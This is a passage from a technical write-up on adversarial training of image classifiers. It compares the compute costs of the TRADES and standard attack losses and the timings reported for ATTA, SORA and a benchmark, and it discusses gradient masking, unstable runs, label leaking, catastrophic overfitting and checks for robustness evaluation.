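| Standard | Divergence, prediction stored | 7 | 34 |
| Standard | Divergence, prediction recomputed | 7 | 43 |
| TRADES | Label | 9 | 36 |
| TRADES | Divergence, prediction stored | 10 | 37 |
| TRADES | Divergence, prediction recomputed | 10 | 46 |

With the TRADES training loss and ten attack steps, the divergence attack adds 3% to the total compute if the code stores the natural prediction and 28% if it recomputes the prediction at each step. With one step, it adds 11% either way, because both versions make one clean forward pass for the attack.

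TRADES can avoid the extra pass, because its training loss already needs a forward pass on the clean images. That pass can run first, with a constant copy of its output used in the attack and its computation graph kept for the weight update. *SORA* can count 12 forward passes this way: ten for the attack, one for the clean images and one for the finished adversarial examples. Sharing the pass requires the attack and the update to use the same clean predictions. In some implementations these differ, because batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, behaves differently in the two steps.

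An attack needs gradients only for the inputs, so efficient code can skip the weight gradients and roughly halve the computation in each of the attack's backward passes. Recomputing the natural prediction would then add 38% to the total computation for ten-step TRADES instead of 28%.

### Checking the count against measured times

Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA with both training losses on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Both versions ran for 40 epochs and used the label attack, so the difference in time comes from the training loss.

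| Steps per epoch | Standard loss | TRADES loss | Measured increase | Increase by the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 min | 199 min | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 196 min | 261 min | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 267 min | 320 min | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 690 min | 752 min | 9% | 9% |

The agreement is close, considering how much the count leaves out. Each extra attack step took about 62 minutes over the whole run, and the TRADES training loss added between 53 and 65 minutes. A backward pass in the attack therefore seems to have taken about as long as one in the weight update, as assumed in the table of passes.

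We can also use these times to estimate how long training with the divergence attack would have taken on the same system. If one attack step per batch takes 62 minutes over 40 epochs, and a forward pass is one of its three units, then one forward pass per batch takes about 21 minutes. Computing the natural prediction once per batch and storing it would have raised the ten-step TRADES time from 752 to about 773 minutes, and recomputing it at every step would have raised it to about 960.

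### Why the baseline times do not isolate the attack loss

Zheng and colleagues also timed standard adversarial training and TRADES without reuse, each with its original attack loss. These times may not be a direct comparison of the two attacks. In the last column, the lower figure is for a stored natural prediction and the higher one is for a recomputed prediction.

| Dataset and steps | Standard | TRADES | Measured increase | Increase by the count |
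|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 step | 435 min | 592 min | 36% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 2,027 min | 2,028 min | 0% | 12–39% |
| MNIST, 1 step | 226 s | 583 s | 158% | 67% |
| MNIST, 10 steps | 1,649 s | 1,823 s | 11% | 12–39% |
| MNIST, 40 steps | 3,933 s | 6,544 s | 66% | 3–35% |

The attack loss can't explain the pattern of measured differences in training time. Even if computing the natural prediction took no time, TRADES should take longer than standard adversarial training because it also updates the weights on clean images, but the two take almost the same time with ten steps on CIFAR-10. With 40 steps on MNIST, the gap is nearly twice what recomputing the prediction would produce.

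The methods differ in both training loss and software. Zheng and colleagues ran each method with its original developers' code and recommended settings. Zhang and colleagues wrote their code in PyTorch, while Mądry and colleagues used TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The same calculation can run at different speeds in the two libraries.

The number of epochs probably also differed. Zheng and colleagues specify 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 60 on MNIST for ATTA, but give no epoch counts for the baselines. *pytorch adversarial training*, an independent reimplementation that follows the learning-rate schedule of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code, runs for 76,000 weight updates, or about 195 epochs with batches of 128 images. That is nearly five times ATTA's 40.

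Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images took 55 minutes, while the weight updates in ten-step adversarial training took 214 minutes, excluding the 1,813 minutes spent on the attack. Each weight update requires the same passes in both cases, so the adversarial run must have had more updates or slower ones.

A fair timing comparison would change only the attack loss and keep the program, training loss, number of epochs and graphics card the same.

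### Where ATTA's speed-up comes from

On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with ten steps takes 2,027 minutes and ATTA with one step takes 134, a ratio of 15.1. The paper subtracts one from this ratio to get its headline result, "14.1× faster". On MNIST, the times are 3,933 and 297 seconds, a ratio of 13.2.

ATTA's ten-step run lets us split the 15.1-fold speedup into two factors. Going from the ten-step baseline to ten-step ATTA cut the training time from 2,027 to 690 minutes, a factor of 2.9. Reusing perturbations doesn't reduce the computation in each step, which still needs a forward and a backward pass, so this factor must come from the shorter schedule or faster code. Going from ten steps to one cut the time from 690 to 134 minutes, a factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from counting passes.

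Reuse may also contribute to the first factor. Zheng and colleagues argue that stronger accumulated perturbations help the network converge faster, which would allow fewer epochs. They did not run the baseline for 40 epochs, so its robustness on the shorter schedule is unknown. With 40 steps on MNIST, where the baseline and ATTA made the same number of attack steps per epoch, standard ATTA was slower, taking 4,650 seconds against the baseline's 3,933.

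YOPO, another fast method, is a fairer comparison because ATTA adopted YOPO's 40-epoch schedule. On CIFAR-10, YOPO took 335 minutes and reached 48.24% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while one-step ATTA took 134 minutes and reached 50.96%.

For TRADES, ATTA needed three steps to come close to the baseline's robustness. It reached 56.36% under PGD-20 in 320 minutes, compared with 56.6% in 2,028 minutes for the baseline. The baseline took 6.3 times as long, but it used the divergence attack, while ATTA used the label attack. Counting passes, a three-step TRADES update takes 15 units with the label attack. With the divergence attack, it takes 16 if the code stores the natural prediction and 18 if it recomputes it, so the attack loss can explain only a small part of the time saved.

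### Recent single-step methods

Recent single-step methods also save time by making fewer passes. The method in *SORA* needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, one pair for its label attack and one for the weight update. Setting the step size takes almost no extra computation, because the method extends the backward pass of each weight update to the input layer and uses the result for the next batch. *SORA* lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes for standard adversarial training with PGD-10, and 12 forward and 11 backward for TRADES. It counts the TRADES weight update as a single backward pass, although that pass covers both the clean and the perturbed images.

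SORA takes 6 of the units used above per batch and ten-step TRADES takes at least 36, so SORA should be about six times faster for the same number of epochs. The paper plots both methods' training times for 30 epochs on an RTX 4090 but does not list them in minutes.

SORA takes less compute but produces less robust models. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SORA reached 43.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.15% for PGD-10 training and 46.50% for TRADES. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, the gap was much larger: 35.54% for SORA, 50.70% for PGD-10 training and 48.28% for TRADES.

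In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) give exact times for more than twenty methods, which they reimplemented in one codebase and trained for 100 epochs. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Time | Peak memory | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB | 43.09% |
| One step, start from earlier gradients | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB | 49.89% |
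| PGD | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB | 44.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 50.49% |

The second method, FGSM-PGI from Jia and colleagues, came within 0.6 points of PGD with weight averaging and took 38% as long. Plain PGD is a less suitable comparison because the single-step methods also averaged their weights. The benchmark does not include TRADES, so it gives reliable timings for reducing the number of steps but none for changing the attack loss.

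### Memory

FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more memory than the one-step method with a random start. Storing one 32-bit number for every colour value in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 0.6 GB, so saved perturbations or gradients could account for at least half of the increase. FGSM-PGI's regulariser may account for some of the rest, because it compares predictions on two versions of each image.

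This storage grows with the dataset. A full set of perturbations takes about 4.9 GB for TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels, and about 770 GB for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, which is why Huang and colleagues shrank each perturbation before storing it. Their method, ATAS, needed too much memory to run on TinyImageNet with an RTX 4090 in the *SORA* experiments. A program can keep the perturbations in main memory instead, but it then has to move them to and from the graphics card for every batch.

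The extra memory that TRADES needs is different because it depends on the batch size. *SORA* estimates that TRADES needs about three times as much memory per batch as standard adversarial training. Much of this comes from the training loss, because the weight update needs the layer outputs for both clean and perturbed images. Switching TRADES to the label attack would not change that. It would reduce memory use during the attack only if the code had been recording the clean forward pass at each step. In that case, storing the natural prediction as a constant would save the same memory without changing the attack.

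## False robustness and unstable training

A network can have a low loss under attack without being robust if the attack stops finding harmful perturbations. This happens with both attack losses. Some TRADES runs, which use the divergence attack, end with PGD results that greatly overstate their robustness. For the label attack, the best-known failures come from single-step training, where robustness can vanish within one epoch.

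### How training can defeat its own attack

Let T be the training loss and $\hat\delta$ the perturbation that the attack finds. The loss that training measures is

$$T(\theta,\hat\delta) = \max_{\delta} T(\theta,\delta) - \Big[\max_{\delta} T(\theta,\delta) - T(\theta,\hat\delta)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the loss the attack finds falls short of the worst-case loss. Suppose the worst-case loss is 1.9 and the attack finds 1.8. If the attack later finds only 0.5, the training loss is the same whether the worst case has dropped to 0.6 or is still 1.9 and the attack has become much less effective.

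The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant and leaves out how the new weights will affect the next search. It therefore isn't designed to weaken the attack, but it can still do so. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared a network that had just lost its robustness in single-step training with a running average of its weights that was still robust. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% in relative terms.

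An attack that searches the same permitted perturbations without gradients, such as Square Attack, can expose the problem. If it fools the network on many images that survived a long PGD search, adversarial examples existed and the gradients failed to lead PGD to them. A drop in accuracy from PGD to the full AutoAttack is less specific evidence, since AutoAttack also contains stronger gradient attacks. In the *SORA* experiments, networks trained with ten-step standard adversarial training or TRADES lost between 4 and 5.4 points from PGD-10 to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a gap of that size is not alarming.

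### Unstable TRADES runs

Two TRADES runs with the same settings can end very differently. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with β = 3 and a batch size of 256:

| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

Anyone who chose between these networks by PGD-10 accuracy would pick the unstable one, which has about half the AutoAttack accuracy of the other. Its PGD-10 accuracy of 28.7% does not look suspicious by itself. In the *SORA* experiments, TRADES with β = 6 reached 28.16% under PGD-10 on the same architecture and dataset, and those networks kept 22.79% under AutoAttack.

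Unstable runs are more likely with a small β, small batches, a high learning rate or a dataset with many classes. Some of these runs recover later in training.

One way to look for them is to check whether the attack has finished its search. Let g be the gradient of the attack loss at the final perturbation δ. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g$$

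The FOSC is how much the loss could still rise within the limit if it were linear around δ. In the two-pixel example, the search started at offsets of −3 and −7 levels, where the gradient was about 0.06 and −0.07. With a limit of eight levels, the FOSC at that point is 1.04 − 0.31 = 0.73. At the final offsets of +8 and −8 it is zero, because both offsets have reached the limit in the direction of the gradient. A high value after ten steps means that the search has not converged, which suggests a jagged loss surface. One proposed remedy for TRADES is to add Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever the FOSC exceeds a threshold. But a low FOSC does not prove that the search worked well, since g, and therefore the FOSC, is also nearly zero on a flat part of the loss surface.

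A possible cause is that the attack and the training loss in TRADES both depend on the difference between the network's natural prediction p and its perturbed prediction q. The attack follows $J^\top(q-p)$, and the KL term in the training loss pulls q and p together. If the network learns to output p at a point the search visits, the attack has no gradient there, even if the prediction is very different slightly further away. For the cat picture with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence attack's logit gradient at such a point is zero, while the label attack's is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

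The label attack has this advantage only at isolated points. If the prediction is constant throughout a small region, changing pixels within that region doesn't affect the probabilities, so both attacks stall. Something similar probably happened in the unstable run, because the PGD-10 test also failed, and PGD-10 tests normally maximise cross-entropy to the label.

Fewer runs are unstable when β is larger, which also doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. A larger β puts more weight on closing the gap between the outputs, so we might expect it to cause more unstable runs.

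### Is the attack loss or the training loss responsible?

Adversarial logit pairing penalises the output gap but uses a label attack, and Gowal and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks later broke. Using a label attack instead of a divergence attack is therefore not enough to make training on an output gap safe.

MART also combines a label attack with a KL term in the training loss, and Gowal and colleagues found that it tends to cause moderate gradient masking. In the most extreme case, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under their stronger set of attacks. But MART's other loss terms differ from those of TRADES, so the KL term may not have caused the masking.

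The four combinations of attack and training loss give a more direct comparison. The drop in accuracy from the weaker test, PGD-40 with a margin loss, to the strong one roughly measures masking. With the TRADES training loss on CIFAR-10 alone, the drop was 1.43 points after training with the label attack and 1.94 after training with the divergence attack. With extra images, the label attack had the larger drop, at 2.27 points compared with 1.66. With the standard training loss, the divergence attack had the smaller drop with or without extra images.

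So the grid shows no sign that the divergence attack causes more masking on average. It can't rule out occasional failures, because each TRADES figure comes from the better of two networks. If one run in ten were unstable, about four in five pairs would contain no unstable network. However, the better network was chosen by PGD-40 accuracy on held-out images, which might well favor an unstable network, and still no gap like the 18.3 points above appeared.

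An experimenter could settle the question by training TRADES dozens of times with each attack, at settings where instability is common, and counting the unstable runs. If the label attack produced fewer of them, the attack loss would be at least partly responsible. If the counts were the same, the KL term in the training loss would be the more likely cause.

TRADES can also be the more stable method. When Dong and colleagues trained on random labels, only TRADES converged at first, and they traced the difference to unstable gradients in standard adversarial training. Adding a clean-image term to the loss was enough to make training with the label attack converge too, so the training loss again seems to matter more than the attack.

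TRADES can also fail without producing false robustness. In the *SORA* experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between runs. Networks that assign every image to the most common class get the same score on this dataset, so the ResNet-18 had almost certainly learned to do that. PreActResNet-18, a slightly different architecture, reached 48.28% under AutoAttack with the same training method.

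### A stronger attack loss that increased masking

The margin loss gives better evidence that the attack loss alone can cause masking. It appeals to attackers because it tends to find errors in fewer steps than cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues used it to generate training examples while keeping each training loss unchanged:

| Training loss | Data | Clean accuracy | PGD-40, margin loss | Strong test | Drop |
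|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 points |
| Standard | With extra images | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 points |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 points |
| TRADES | With extra images | 86.88% | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 points |

For the label and divergence attacks, the drops were between 1.4 and 3.1 points. The margin-trained networks had become better at resisting the attack they trained on and worse at resisting others. In all four settings, the margin-trained network was more robust than the other two under PGD-40, which maximises the same margin loss. Under the strong test, it was the least robust in three settings and only 0.26 points above the worst in the fourth.

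The targeted attack in the strong test also maximises a margin, but it uses more steps and restarts than PGD-40. The strong test may therefore have succeeded because it searched more thoroughly rather than because it used other losses.

Masking was less severe with the TRADES training loss, so the KL term is hard to call a general cause of false robustness. The term is associated with false robustness in unstable TRADES runs and perhaps in MART, but it reduced the harm from the margin attack.

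An attack loss that finds more errors on a fixed, trained network is not necessarily better for training, because the network adapts to the attack as it trains.

### Label leaking

The label attack has its own weakness in single-step training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that networks trained on one-step label attacks could classify the perturbed images more accurately than the clean ones. They called this label leaking because the perturbation reveals the true label.

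A two-class linear model shows how. Let the score be $w^\top x$ and the label y be +1 or −1. The one-step label attack adds

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

There are only two possible perturbations, one for each label. A more flexible network can learn to recognise them and predict the label without using the image itself. In a deep network the perturbation also depends on the image, but one gradient step may still leave a recognisable trace of the label.

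Kurakin and colleagues proposed attacking the class that the network predicts instead of the true class. The perturbation then encodes the predicted class, which is wrong for images that the network misclassifies. But once the network classifies most training images correctly, the predicted class is usually the true one. A network that infers the class from the perturbation can still get nearly all of those images right, so this change limits the advantage from label leaking but doesn't remove it.

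For the same linear model, a one-step divergence attack that starts from random noise η adds

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w^\top \eta)\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

This pattern depends on the noise and contains no information about the label. It also moves the image towards the correct class about half the time, which is another reason the perturbed image is a poor training example.

### Catastrophic overfitting

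After catastrophic overfitting, a network can classify images perturbed by a one-step attack more accurately than clean images. In the *SORA* experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks from a random start correctly classified 84.12% of clean images and 92.10% of images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy fell to 0.06% under PGD-10 and to zero under AutoAttack.

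Such networks overfit to the size of the perturbation as well as its direction. A PreActResNet-18 that had collapsed after training at 8/255 kept 91.33% accuracy against one-step perturbations of 5/255 but only 38.17% against smaller ones of 3/255. A PGD attack, which can use any perturbation within the limit, reduced its accuracy to less than 0.2% at either size.

Pan saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches to see how the collapse happens. Between two consecutive saves, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under PGD-3, a shorter attack, rose to 86% and so did not reveal the collapse. The images that the network classified by the smallest margin tended to lose their robustness first.

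Researchers disagree about what the network learns to exploit, which matters for the choice of attack loss. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* attributes the collapse to label information in the perturbations, which connects it to label leaking. If that is right, a divergence attack should be less vulnerable. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* separates the information in the image from the information in the perturbation and finds that networks learn to fit the latter. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger and attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that one step can produce. If either of these two explanations is right, changing the attack loss would not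 help much, because a one-step divergence attack is just as restricted.

The remedies mostly leave the label attack in place. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes temporarily switching to PGD training whenever the collapse appears. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops too far. With this safeguard, a single-step method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in any of four runs. But both remedies use PGD to detect trouble, so they would not be triggered by an unstable TRADES run in which PGD-10 accuracy goes up.

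In most CIFAR settings, *SORA*, which randomises its step sizes, came within about 1.5 points of the best single-step alternative that avoided collapse, and it did much better than most alternatives on PathMNIST. Part of that lead may reflect tuning, because PathMNIST was also used to set two of its parameters. Raising one of them, a constant in the step-size formula, from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy there from 45.56% to 19.90%. With a WideResNet-28-10 on TinyImageNet, SORA reached 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, a simpler method that starts from larger random noise, reached 16.58%.

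### Single-step attacks on the output gap

There is little evidence on how a pure single-step divergence attack performs. Zheng and colleagues' one-step TRADES run without reuse did poorly under PGD-20 but showed no collapse. However, PGD accuracy does not always reveal a collapse, as the unstable TRADES run showed.

The closest case with AutoAttack results is NuAT, which penalises the difference between a batch's clean and perturbed outputs, measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). NuAT uses this penalty in both the attack and the training loss, along with cross-entropy to the label. The description of the baseline in *SORA* also gives the ordinary one-step label attack as the source of its examples, so those runs may have used the penalty only in training. The CIFAR-10 results were:

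| Method and network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT, PreActResNet-18 | 75.09% | 50.28% | 45.90% |
| NuAT, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 35.53% | 18.60% |
| NuAT, SENet-18 | 86.39% | 30.74% | 10.53% |
| NuAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 86.53% | 29.37% | 7.13% |
| SORA, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.44% | 49.46% | 44.96% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.43% | 52.14% | 47.77% |

NuAT was the most robust single-step method in the comparison on one network. On the other three, its accuracy was 17 to 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, a gap about as large as in the unstable TRADES run. Its AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 also varied by 19 points between runs, so some runs probably stayed robust while others failed.

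Pan tested a related penalty with an attack that certainly used only the label. The training loss penalised the gap between the clean and perturbed logits, and half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Plain single-step training collapsed in all three runs that Pan tracked, so the penalty may have helped. But the penalty destroyed the robustness when Pan measured the gap from the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image. Training then flattened the direction that the attack needed to follow. This is close to the suspected mechanism in TRADES, although the attack loss here did not include an output gap.

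### Checks for either loss

Most of these failures are easy to detect if the test doesn't depend on the attack used in training.

1. Run AutoAttack on the final network, and on a few hundred held-out images at several points during training. If the drop from PGD-10 is well above five points on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, look at Square Attack separately.
2. Don't choose the final weights by a short PGD test alone. Confirm the choice with AutoAttack on held-out images, because masking can make the worst network look best.
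3. Test with a label attack even if training used the divergence attack. The divergence attack is too weak to measure robustness.
4. Increase the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 or more and add restarts. Accuracy should level off quickly.
5. Vary the size of the perturbation. Accuracy should fall as the limit grows, and accuracy on attacked images should not exceed clean accuracy.
6. Train with several random seeds and report every run. An average can hide one failure, and a single run can miss it.
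7. Count how often the network predicts each class, in case it gives the same answer to everything.

A warning before the collapse is also useful in single-step training. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradient used in the attack and the input gradient at the finished adversarial example. Obtaining both gradients takes almost no extra computation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated.

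Another possible warning is the number of training examples whose loss falls under attack instead of rising. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a few such examples before the collapse, though in the *SORA* run their number began to climb only after the accuracies had separated. For the divergence attack, this check should track the KL divergence that the attack is meant to raise, because cross-entropy to the label can fall even when the attack works as intended, as it did for the misclassified cat picture.
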